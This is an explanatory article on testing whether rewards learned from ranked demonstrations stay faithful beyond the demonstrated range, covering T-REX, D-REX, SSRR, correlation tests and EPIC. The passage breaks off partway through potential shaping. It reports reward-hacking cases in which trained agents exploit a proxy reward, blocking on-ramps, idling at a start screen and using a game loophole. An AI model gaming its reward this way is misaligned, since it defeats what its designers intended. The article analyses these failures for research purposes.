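# Measuring whether a learned reward stays faithful beyond the demonstrated performance range

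## Rewards learned from ranked demonstrations, and what it means for them to stay faithful

In machine learning, reward learning means inferring a goal from human behaviour or judgement so that a computer can pursue it. One family of methods learns from imperfect demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, and aims to outperform them all. These methods work only if the inferred goal still agrees with the intended one in situations that no demonstration reached. Researchers have devised several tests of that agreement, which differ in how much they can reveal before a system goes wrong.

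Reinforcement learning trains an *agent*, such as a robot or a program that plays video games, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a *state* (the angles of its joints, the picture on the screen) and takes an *action*, which leads to a new state. It picks actions according to a rule called its *policy*, and the record of one run is a *trajectory*. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each transition from one state to the next. The sum of these numbers along a trajectory is its *return*. Many formulations multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A policy's return is the average return of the trajectories it produces, and training adjusts the policy to raise that average.

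In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody can reliably write down a reward for a household chore, so developers fit one to data from people and train the policy on it. This fitted function is the *learned reward*, while the *true reward* is the function that represents what people want. Each trajectory therefore has a *true return*, calculated from the true reward, and a *predicted return*, calculated from the learned reward.

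### Why rank the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Its standard versions look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is near-optimal, which limits how well a policy trained on that reward can perform. Suppose someone drives a simulated car round a track at 60 km/h because she cannot control it any faster. A reward that makes her laps optimal cannot also rate a lap at 90 km/h above them, so training a policy on it does not favour driving faster. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, grant that some versions tolerate occasional mistakes but hold that performance stays tied to the demonstrator's. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, say that methods still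 typically assume an optimal demonstrator, and that maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, good or bad.

If we add some slower laps and rank them all, the reward has to place a lap at 60 above one at 40, and one at 40 above one at 20. The obvious reward that fits this ranking increases with speed, so it places a lap at 90 higher still. A ranking also rules out degenerate rewards such as zero everywhere, which makes any single demonstration optimal but cannot place one demonstration above another.

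*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) shows that a reward fitted to an expert alone can make the expert optimal and still give equal returns to two other policies, one far worse than the other. Ranking all three distinguishes those two policies. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison also removes part of the space of possible weights. Random cuts would remove x% of that space after log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons, so seven would remove 99%.

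Real comparisons are not random cuts, a limitation acknowledged in the same paper. Twelve ranked demonstrations yield 66 pairs, but when the reward is a weighted sum, the 11 comparisons between neighbours already imply the other 55. Ranking narrows the choice of reward but does not determine it. Kim and colleagues construct datasets in which a mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour, yet the reward fitted to the ranking still rates the truly best policy as suboptimal by a fixed amount.

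### T-REX, step by step

Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), from the first of the two 2019 papers, made ranked demonstrations work on hard tasks. It takes trajectories τ₁ to τₘ, ordered from worst to best, and needs only their states and that order, not scores or the demonstrator's actions.

A neural network r̂ with adjustable weights θ then maps each state to a number. In the Atari video-game experiments a state was a stack of four screen frames, with the score and the number of lives blanked out so that the network could not simply read off the answer. Summing the network's outputs over the states of trajectory τₖ gives its predicted return, written Gₖ below. Training adjusts θ to minimize this loss, summed over pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ:

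$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{(i,j)} \log \frac{e^{G_j}}{e^{G_i} + e^{G_j}}, \qquad G_k = \sum_{s \in \tau_k} \hat{r}_\theta(s)$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct order. If the better trajectory has a predicted return of 3 and the worse one 2, the fraction is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the two predictions are swapped, the fraction drops to 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* describes this as binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-way classification, with the two possible orders as the classes. The loss depends only on the difference between the two predicted returns, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

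Sixty-six pairs are few for training a neural network, so T-REX cuts the trajectories into short pieces and compares those. On simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step pieces and labelled each piece with the rank of the trajectory it came from. For most of the Atari games they drew 6,000 pairs of pieces, each 50 to 100 observations long. They started the piece from the better game no earlier than the piece from the worse one, which favours rewards that grow as the game progresses. The labels are noisy, because a good stretch of a poor game is ranked below a poor stretch of a good one. Short pieces failed altogether in the racing game Enduro, so they went back to thinned-out versions of whole trajectories. *SPLASH!* (2025), a later method for long adversarial tasks, likewise identifies the lack of comparability between sections of a long task as a probable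 source of trouble.

The last step is to train a policy on the learned reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, for 50 million frames in the Atari case. This training uses no human input and no true reward. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games.

### Where the data stop

Every term in the loss is a sum over states that occur in some demonstration, so two networks that agree on those states have the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. In practice, they differ in how they generalize from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones.

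The *demonstrated range* is the interval of true returns from the worst demonstration to the best. The ranking contains no comparisons above this range, so every predicted return there is an extrapolation. The extrapolation can be mild if a better trajectory passes through familiar states and merely spends more time in the good ones. Even then, the rewards for single states may be wrong, because the loss constrains only how sums of rewards compare. Other improvements pass through states that nobody demonstrated, and the data contain no direct evidence about those states. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the network could overfit to the ranking. They suggest that the many pairwise constraints limit overfitting and that this likely explains their results, but they don't prove it.

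The second 2019 paper gives a sufficient condition for success, which shows how much one would have to know. Let ε(s) be the difference between true and learned reward in state s. The trained policy is certain to beat the average demonstration if

$$J^{*} - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\max_s|\epsilon(s)|}{1-\gamma}$$

where J* is the best achievable true return, J_demo the demonstrations' average, and ε_Φ the largest difference, over all features, between how much of a feature the truly optimal policy accumulates and how much the trained one does. Take γ = 0.99 and true rewards between 0 and 1. No return can then exceed 100, so the left side is at most 100, while the last term is 200 times the largest error. One state anywhere with an error of 0.5 makes the condition impossible to meet. Failing it does not doom the policy, since the condition is only sufficient. But the error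 that counts is the largest over all states, and demonstrations cannot reveal it in states they never visit.

"Better than the demonstrator" can mean better than the average demonstration or, more strongly, better than the best one, and the same paper distinguishes the two. Beating the best demonstration means performing beyond the demonstrated range.

That paper also introduces D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), which needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, makes that policy act at random for varying fractions of the time, and ranks trajectories with less of this noise higher. On the walking robots, 20 noise levels with five runs each gave 100 ranked trajectories, which go into T-REX unchanged. The noise extends the data down towards random behaviour, but the best trajectories stay roughly at the demonstrator's level.

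Both methods remain in use. *SPLASH!* is inspired by D-REX and uses it as a benchmark, and *TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX loss to learning from a fixed dataset. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model for robots partly on comparisons between whole trajectories, including failed ones.

### Three things "faithful" could mean

A learned reward is *faithful* if it ranks behaviours in the same order as the true reward, including behaviours better than any demonstration. This definition doesn't specify which behaviours to compare or how much disagreement to tolerate, and the literature uses at least three standards.

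The loosest sense of faithfulness is *return correlation*, which means that trajectories with higher predicted returns tend to have higher true returns. It is measured over a stated set of trajectories, and the result depends on that set.

A stricter standard requires the learned and true rewards to put policies in the same order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they order some pair of policies oppositely. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the learned reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1 against 0) above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more (2 against 1). If it counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A reversal does exist if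 the robot can act randomly, because cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 has a lower true return than cleaning the kitchen for certain (0.9 against 1) but a higher predicted one (0.9 against 0). The paper proves that when all randomized policies are included, two rewards avoid every reversal only if they order policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Hardly any reward fitted to data will meet this standard, so a useful test has to measure how far the reward falls short.

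The third standard concerns only the outcome of training. *Regret* is the true return lost by following one policy instead of a better one, usually the best available, and a learned reward is faithful in this sense if optimizing it leads to little regret. Identical ordering guarantees this, as long as training finds the best policy, but low regret does not guarantee identical ordering. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three places an agent might go. The user ranks them A, B, C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so there is no regret. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

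Correlation, for its part, does not guarantee low regret:

- Four demonstrated trajectories have true returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and predicted returns 1, 2, 3, 4.
- One trajectory that nobody demonstrated has true return 0 and predicted return 9.

The correlation is perfect over the demonstrations, but a policy trained on the learned reward will choose the fifth trajectory if it can find it, and will then do worse than the worst demonstration. Adding such a trajectory to the test set may lower the correlation only slightly. If a hundred trajectories have true returns 1 to 100, each predicted exactly, and one more has true return 0 and predicted return 110, the correlation over all 101 is still 0.93, even though the worst trajectory has the highest predicted return.

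The same thing happens in less contrived settings. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that true reward fell in most of the environments it examined, despite a significant positive correlation between the substitute and true rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The hand-written substitute reward was average speed, and the true reward was short total commuting time. The two correlate under normal driving. A policy trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps so that the highway ran freely, and true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

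### The tests, and the true reward they need

There are three kinds of test available. *Return comparison* compares predicted and true returns on trajectories outside the training data, ideally ones better than any demonstration. A *reward distance* compares the two reward functions directly over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions, after removing differences that cannot change behaviour, and some of these distances provide bounds on regret. *Policy-based evaluation* trains a policy on the learned reward and scores it with the true reward. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that return comparison gives evidence only about the distribution it tests, and optimization moves the policy away from that distribution. The examples above share this limit.

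In their usual form, all three need the true reward, so they are suited to benchmarks, where researchers already know it. Researchers rank the demonstrations by a game score or the distance a simulated robot travels, hide that measure while training the reward and the policy, and then use it to evaluate the result. Gleave and colleagues note that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. A benchmark can show how often a method produces faithful rewards on similar tasks, but someone who has fitted a reward to ranked demonstrations of a household chore has no true returns to compare with the predicted ones.

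The quality of the ranking is equally hard to check in real use. In one set of Atari experiments, the T-REX team replaced the game's ranking with majority votes from paid online workers who watched pairs of videos. The workers agreed with the true order on 88% of the labelled pairs in Breakout and on 59% in Enduro, where the trained policy then scored next to nothing. Calculating these percentages required the game score, and without it the Enduro labels would have looked as reliable as any others.

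## Comparing predicted and true returns on trajectories better than the demonstrations

Comparing returns is the simplest of the three tests. Brown and colleagues applied it to T-REX in 2019, and several later papers on imperfect demonstrations did the same, but there is no common protocol. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) say that the literature has no well-defined way to evaluate a reward. Published correlations differ in which trajectories they cover and how those trajectories were generated.

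### From trajectories to a coefficient

The researcher first needs trajectories with true returns above the demonstrated range. On a benchmark, these usually come from a second policy trained on the true reward. Its true return rises gradually during training, so copies saved along the way, called *checkpoints*, produce trajectories ranging from very poor to expert. Brown and colleagues trained such a policy for simulated robots with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They saved a checkpoint every 5 training steps for 500 steps and recorded a trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each. Their poorest set of demonstrations was the worst 9 or 12 of these trajectories, which left dozens of better ones for testing. For D-REX, they took test trajectories from PPO policies that had trained on the true reward for longer than the demonstrator had.

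Holding back the best of the existing trajectories for testing avoids the need for a second policy. In *Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Konar, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied T-REX to sharing out traffic in a simulated mobile-phone network. They recorded 100 trajectories from a controller that acted at random, trained the reward on the worst 70 and tested it on the best 30. Because all 100 came from the same random controller, the test trajectories were better only by chance.

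Researchers then calculate the true and predicted returns of every trajectory and plot the predicted return against the true return. The two rewards have different units, so they usually rescale the predicted returns to the range of the true ones, which does not affect the correlation. If the learned reward is faithful, the points keep rising to the right of the best demonstration. If they level off there, the learned reward assigns similar returns to good and better trajectories, and if they fall, it assigns higher returns to the worse ones.

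Finally, the researcher computes a correlation coefficient, once for the trajectories inside the demonstrated range and once for those above it. Only the correlation above the range tests extrapolation, because the one for the training trajectories mostly confirms that training worked. Kharyal and colleagues prove an idealized version of this second point for their method, which learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". When the ratings contain no errors, the rewards that minimize their training loss are exactly those that put trajectories with different ratings in the right order.

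### Pearson correlation and rank correlation

*Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For trajectories with true returns xᵢ and predicted returns yᵢ, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between predicted and true returns is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and about 0 when there is no linear trend. Gleave and colleagues use the same coefficient to define a distance between rewards.

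A rank correlation uses only the order in which each reward ranks the trajectories. *Kendall's tau* is (P − Q) divided by the total number of pairs of trajectories, where P is the number of pairs that both rewards put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on predicting rewards with pretrained vision models, notes that without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

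Ties are common in games. In Enduro, the agent that supplied T-REX's demonstrations scored nothing at all in its first 3,000 training updates. A variant called tau-b adjusts for them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses tau-b to compare a reward's ordering with a person's preferences, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes it as

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

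where X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward being tested and Y₀ those tied only in the reference ordering. Take four trajectories, two of which have a true return of 0, and a learned reward that orders the other five pairs correctly. Plain tau is 5/6, or 0.83, and tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91.

The two kinds of coefficient can disagree. Suppose five trajectories have true returns of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and predicted returns of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The order is correct, so tau is 1, but Pearson's correlation is only 0.76. The spacing doesn't matter if the policy can pick a single trajectory, because the one with the highest predicted return is also the best. But it can matter if the policy produces a mix of trajectories, because a policy's return is an average. A policy that produces the first trajectory half the time and the last one otherwise has a true return of 3 and a predicted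 return of about 5,000. It scores higher under the learned reward than a policy that always produces the fourth trajectory, which has a true return of 4 and a predicted return of 1,000. It therefore makes sense to report both coefficients.

Rankings give the learned reward little information about how far apart returns should be. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show this for D-REX with three trajectories at different noise levels. If the highest and lowest predicted returns stay fixed, the loss is smallest when the middle one is exactly halfway between them. This is true whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise presumably performs almost as well as one with none.

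### Why the two ranges need separate figures

Pooling all the trajectories can hide a complete failure above the demonstrated range:

| | True returns | Predicted returns | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| Four better trajectories | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 9, 8 | −1.00 |
| All eight | | | 0.91 |

The pooled figure mostly reflects the gap between the two groups. The learned reward ranks the second group above the first but orders every pair within the second group incorrectly. A policy that maximizes this reward would get a true return of 8 when 11 was available. Kendall's tau over all eight trajectories is 0.57, which is more of a warning but could still be read as moderate agreement.

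In one traffic scenario, Konar and colleagues found that ordinary T-REX reached a Pearson correlation of 0.99 on the 70 training trajectories but 0.53 on the 30 better ones. Network traffic follows a daily cycle, and the short pieces that T-REX compares may come from different times of day, so 35% of the sampled pairs had labels that contradicted their actual performance. Taking both pieces from the same hours reduced that share to about 15%, and the correlations became 0.98 and 0.93. In a second scenario, the same change lowered the training correlation from 0.98 to 0.94 but raised the correlation on the better trajectories from 0.83 to 0.94. In both scenarios, choosing the reward with the higher training correlation would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the better trajectories.

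A low correlation above the demonstrated range can also mislead, because correlation depends on how widely the true returns are spread. Suppose the predicted return equals the true return plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the true returns have a standard deviation of 50, Pearson's correlation is about 0.98. If their standard deviation is also 10, the correlation drops to 0.71, although the learned reward is just as accurate. *Rewarding DINO* reports a similar effect for the rewards of single states. The same model ranked states by reward much better along expert trajectories than along random ones, even though its training data included both. Rewards on random trajectories stay low and close together, so ranking them depends on small differences.

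In the network example, a narrow spread cannot fully explain the low correlation, because the same 30 trajectories gave 0.53 with one sampling method and 0.93 with the other. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the approximate 95% confidence intervals, about 0.21 to 0.75 and 0.86 to 0.97, do not overlap.

Many tests use few trajectories. T-REX had 12 demonstrations per Atari game, and the D-REX paper describes a held-out Atari set of 15. With 15 trajectories, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.93. This range is too narrow because it assumes the trajectories are independent, while neighbouring checkpoints of one training run tend to behave alike.

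### Longer episodes can produce a high correlation on their own

In many tasks, an episode ends when the agent fails, so better agents produce longer trajectories. A reward of +1 at every step gives a predicted return equal to the trajectory's length, so the predicted return correlates with the true return even though the reward contains no information about the task.

Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The simulator normally ends an episode when the robot enters an "unhealthy" state, such as having fallen over. Under that rule, they write, any positive constant reward could give a nearly perfect correlation. They turned the rule off for every method so that all episodes had the same length.

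Brown and colleagues tested the same worry on Atari by training policies on a constant reward of +1 per step. These policies beat the best demonstration in three of seven games: Beam Rider (5,583.5 against 2,216), Breakout (68.85 against 59) and Q\*bert (17,073.75 against 850). In Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing, they scored 0 and 1. D-REX did better than the constant reward in every game except Pong, so its rewards contained more than a bonus for survival. But because a constant reward is enough to beat the demonstrator in Beam Rider, D-REX's success there is weaker evidence that its learned reward is faithful.

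The constant reward would also be a good baseline for the correlation, because its return depends only on episode length. If episode length alone correlates at 0.9 with the true return, a learned reward's correlation of 0.9 doesn't show that it captures anything more than length. Fixed-length episodes avoid this problem, and where the length has to vary, one can compare the average reward per step.

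### T-REX on eight Atari games

Brown and colleagues plot their comparison but give no coefficients. They judge the extrapolation accurate in five games and the correlation weaker in three. The scores below are true game scores. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 plays, taken from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Agreement beyond the demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
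|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | accurate | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | accurate | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | accurate | 84 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | accurate | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | accurate | 600 | 1,032.5 |
| Pong | weaker | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | weaker | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Hero | weaker | 13,235 | 0 |

In all five games where the learned reward extrapolated accurately, the resulting policy outperformed the best demonstration. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest learned reward in the plotted trajectories was one where every alien was gone and the barriers were still standing, although no demonstration had cleared the aliens. The size of the improvement is harder to predict. Enduro's policy scored seven times as much as the best demonstration, while Seaquest's scored only a quarter more.

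In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Every demonstration was a loss, the closest by six points, and among losing games a longer one is probably closer. This doesn't hold for an agent good enough to win quickly. The T-REX policy did better than the best demonstration but still lost by two points. D-REX had better demonstrations, the best of which won by 14 points, but its policy lost by 9.5 on average, while the policy trained on a constant reward of +1 lost by 5.3.

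Q\*bert has the largest score in the table despite a poor correlation. The policy found a repeatable way to score by luring Coily, a snake that chases the player, off the edge of the pyramid, which no demonstration showed. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues describe a known loophole in the game that allows nearly unlimited points, and they leave Q\*bert out of their average improvement. The constant reward also led to more than 17,000 points, so the score is poor evidence that T-REX learned the aim of the game.

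Hero is the only game in which the policy did worse than the best demonstration, and it scored 0. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and to the game's complexity, since the player has to navigate a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies. When T-REX learned from human players, it also scored below the best demonstration in two other maze games, with 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 550.7 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman. The reward learned for Hero sensibly gave its lowest value to a scene in which the player's own bomb kills him, but the scene with the highest value is hard to interpret.

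The results from these eight games are consistent with the correlation test being useful, but they hardly establish that it is. The only failure occurred in one of the three games with a weak correlation, which would happen by chance with probability 3/8. The other two games with a weak correlation were successes.

### The Ant result, and the reward the policy actually received

T-REX's experiments on simulated robots used several levels of demonstrations, but the published plots cover only the lowest, Stage 1. Predicted and true returns were strongly correlated for the two-legged HalfCheetah and for Hopper, and the policies travelled much farther than the best demonstration (46.90 against 12.52 for HalfCheetah, and 15.13 against 3.70 for Hopper). The correlation was weaker for Ant, which Brown and colleagues connect with T-REX's failure on Ant in Stage 2, where the best demonstration travelled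 54.64 and the T-REX policy only 7.34.

However, the plot shows the Stage 1 reward, learned from the worst 12 trajectories, while the failure came from the Stage 2 reward, learned from the worst 40. In Stage 1, despite the weaker correlation in the plot, the policy beat the best demonstration by 4.93 to 1.56. The two T-REX policies were about equally poor compared with a policy trained on the true reward, which travelled 182.23, and the first counts as a success mainly because its demonstrations hardly moved. Ant's weak correlation may well have been a warning about both rewards, but "better than the demonstrator" is too crude a measure to confirm it.

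A further gap lies between the reward in the plots and the reward used in training. For Atari, T-REX passed each state's predicted reward z through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes it into the interval from 0 to 1. This keeps single states in order but can reorder trajectories:

- One trajectory has predicted rewards of 4 and 0, which sum to 4, or to 1.48 after the sigmoid.
- Another has 1.5 and 1.5, which sum to 3, or to 1.64 after the sigmoid.

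The sigmoid also makes every reward positive. A state with a predicted reward of −2 lowers the return in the plot but adds 0.12 to what the policy receives, so the policy always gets at least a little reward for surviving. This motivated the experiment with a constant reward.

For the robots, Brown and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks and added the simulator's usual penalty for large joint forces. The penalty alone did not make the robots walk, so the learned reward was still essential. But in both sets of experiments, a policy's success or failure is evidence about the altered reward, and a plot of the unaltered reward can only approximately predict how the policy will do.

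### SSRR, D-REX and S3RR

Chen and colleagues report coefficients and policy results for the same tasks. Like D-REX, their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), adds noise to a policy learned from demonstrations, but it estimates how much the noise lowers performance instead of using only the order of the noise levels. It first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrations from a policy's behaviour while the policy is trained to maximize that reward. SSRR uses this rough reward to score trajectories at many noise levels, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and trains a new reward whose predicted returns match the curve. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise during the first step, so that the rough reward is trained on a wider range of states.

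Averaged over five datasets, SSRR's correlations with the true reward were 0.941 for HalfCheetah, 0.940 for Hopper and 0.970 for Ant. With its usual data, D-REX reached 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621. The paper's introduction gives 0.797 for D-REX in Hopper, but the results list that figure for D-REX with data from AIRL. D-REX averages about 0.76 with the introduction's figures, in line with the roughly 0.75 in the abstract, but only 0.48 with its usual data. The low Hopper figure seems to come from the data rather than D-REX's loss, since SSRR did no better on the same data (−0.050) and D-REX reached 0.880 with Noisy-AIRL data.

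*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) replaced the added noise with more systematic ways of making a policy worse. Its method, S3RR, trains several policies with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a penalty that pushes more weights towards zero. The table combines the results of both papers, and its last column divides the trained policy's true return by that of the best demonstration because the papers use different demonstrations.

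| Task | Method | Mean correlation | Policy's true return | Best demonstration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SSRR | 0.941 | 2,853 | 1,085 | 2.6 |
| HalfCheetah | D-REX | 0.845 | 1,619 | 1,085 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 1,246 | 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | S3RR, sparser weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 1,246 | 6.4 |
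| Hopper | SSRR | 0.940 | 3,298 | 1,253 | 2.6 |
| Hopper | D-REX | −0.023 | 1,574 | 1,253 | 1.3 |
| Ant | SSRR | 0.970 | 3,944 | 1,202 | 3.3 |
| Ant | D-REX | 0.621 | 2,185 | 1,202 | 1.8 |
| Ant | S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.941 | 956 | 1,559 | 0.6 |
| Ant | S3RR, smaller networks | 0.816 | 944 | 1,559 | 0.6 |
| Ant | S3RR, sparser weights | 0.741 | 952 | 1,559 | 0.6 |

The three highest correlations go with the three highest ratios, which is some evidence in favour of the test. Below about 0.95, the pattern disappears. SSRR in HalfCheetah and S3RR in Ant both had a correlation of 0.941, but SSRR's policy was 2.6 times as good as the best demonstration, while S3RR's fell well short of it. D-REX produced a better policy in Ant than S3RR did, with a correlation of only 0.621. Chen and colleagues suggest that S3RR failed in Ant because its correlation was lower than SSRR's 0.970, but they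 leave the cause to further analysis. That explanation fits poorly with SSRR's success in HalfCheetah at 0.941. The three S3RR policies in Ant also have almost the same true return, although their correlations range from 0.741 to 0.941, so perhaps they all behaved similarly.

The correlations in the table are averages over five runs, but in both papers the researchers trained policies only on the reward with the highest correlation, which they could identify only because they had the true reward. This makes S3RR's failures more striking, since the reward that failed in HalfCheetah must have had a correlation of at least 0.936. It also makes D-REX's result in Hopper puzzling, because five values with a mean of −0.023 and a standard deviation of 0.129 cannot include one above about 0.24. If the policy came from D-REX's usual data, as the comparison with earlier work suggests, a reward with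 little correlation to the true one produced a policy better than the best demonstration.

These coefficients also don't isolate the trajectories that are better than the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues say they evaluated correlation on both training and test data, but they give only one figure per method and task. The training data are noisy trajectories, most of which are presumably worse than the demonstrations. The test data come from an agent trained on the true reward with Soft Actor-Critic, another standard algorithm, with one trajectory saved every 1,000 training steps. These trajectories range from low to high performance, so many are no better than the demonstrations. In Ant, the demonstrator was such an agent after 650,000 steps. If the test trajectories came from the same run, about 650 of them were saved before the agent reached the demonstrator's level. The correlation above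 the demonstrated range could therefore be much weaker than the overall figure of 0.970, as in the example with eight trajectories.

The same paper reports how often each reward ordered trajectories correctly. D-REX did so 80.2% of the time in Hopper, which corresponds to a tau of 0.60 if there are no ties. That is hard to reconcile with a Pearson correlation of −0.023. Either the accuracy and the correlation were computed on different data, or a few extreme errors removed the linear correlation but left most of the order intact.

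In the published cases, very high correlations between predicted and true returns have usually preceded good policies, but somewhat lower correlations that are still high, such as 0.94, have preceded both success and failure. These cases cover too few tasks, nearly all of them games or simulated walking, to establish a threshold above which a learned reward is safe to optimize.

### Where the better trajectories come from

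The main weakness of the test is that its better trajectories usually come from a policy trained on the true reward, and these may not resemble what a policy trained on the learned reward will do. Adding more tasks and reporting separate figures would not fix this.

Beyond the demonstrated performance range, a learned reward can undervalue good behaviour or overvalue bad behaviour. Checkpoints of a policy trained on the true reward are well suited to finding the first kind of error, because they produce a lot of good behaviour, but poorly suited to finding the second, because training steers the policy away from behaviour with a low true return. Training a policy on the learned reward instead pushes it towards behaviour with a high predicted return, including behaviour that is overvalued.

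Brown and colleagues encountered such a case while developing D-REX for Atari. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen almost indefinitely to collect it. An agent trained on the game score has no reason to do this, so its checkpoints would be unlikely to include a long stay at the start screen, and the correlation between predicted and true returns computed from them could still be high. Because the researchers had seen the trained policy fail, they knew to add four recordings of an agent doing nothing and rank them below everything else, which fixed the problem.

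T-REX's policy for Q\*bert also departed from the demonstrated behaviour when it discovered the trick with Coily, which happened to raise the true score. The mechanism was the same as at the start screen, and a correlation over other trajectories could not have predicted whether the discovery would raise or lower the true score.

Holding back the best existing trajectories, as Konar and colleagues did, avoids training on the true reward but does not solve the problem, because a random controller is even less likely to produce the behaviour an optimizer would find. A more varied test set helps to the extent that someone can guess which behaviour the learned reward might overvalue. The surest way to obtain the relevant trajectories is to train a policy on the learned reward, and that policy's true return is then enough to detect the failure without computing a correlation.

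## Measuring the distance between two reward functions with EPIC

The result of a return comparison depends on which trajectories are used. A reward distance instead compares the two reward functions on single transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which they believe to be the first quantitative way to evaluate a reward function without training a policy. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls EPIC the pioneering work among reward distances.

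### Why subtracting one reward from the other misleads

The obvious way to compare two rewards is to subtract one from the other on many transitions and average the size of the differences. Suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen, the true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, and γ is 0.9. Here are two candidates for the learned reward:

| Step | True reward | Candidate A | Candidate B |
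|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The root-mean-square difference from the true reward is 6.7 for A and 1 for B, so B is closer by this measure. But a robot trained on B stays in the hall, while a robot trained on A goes to the kitchen and stays there, as it would if trained on the true reward.

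Scale is one source of such errors. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the values greatly but leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues also note that if ε is tiny, the rewards εR and −εR are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite order, unless R is constant.

Candidate A differs from the true reward in another way, called *potential shaping*. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. Candidate A is the true reward shaped with a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, so the step from hall to kitchen earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10. Developers often shape rewards because frequent hints about progress make training easier.

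Shaping leaves the optimal behaviour alone because its contributions cancel along a trajectory. The agent collects a state's potential on arriving and pays it back on leaving, and the discounting makes the two amounts match. Over T steps only the ends remain:

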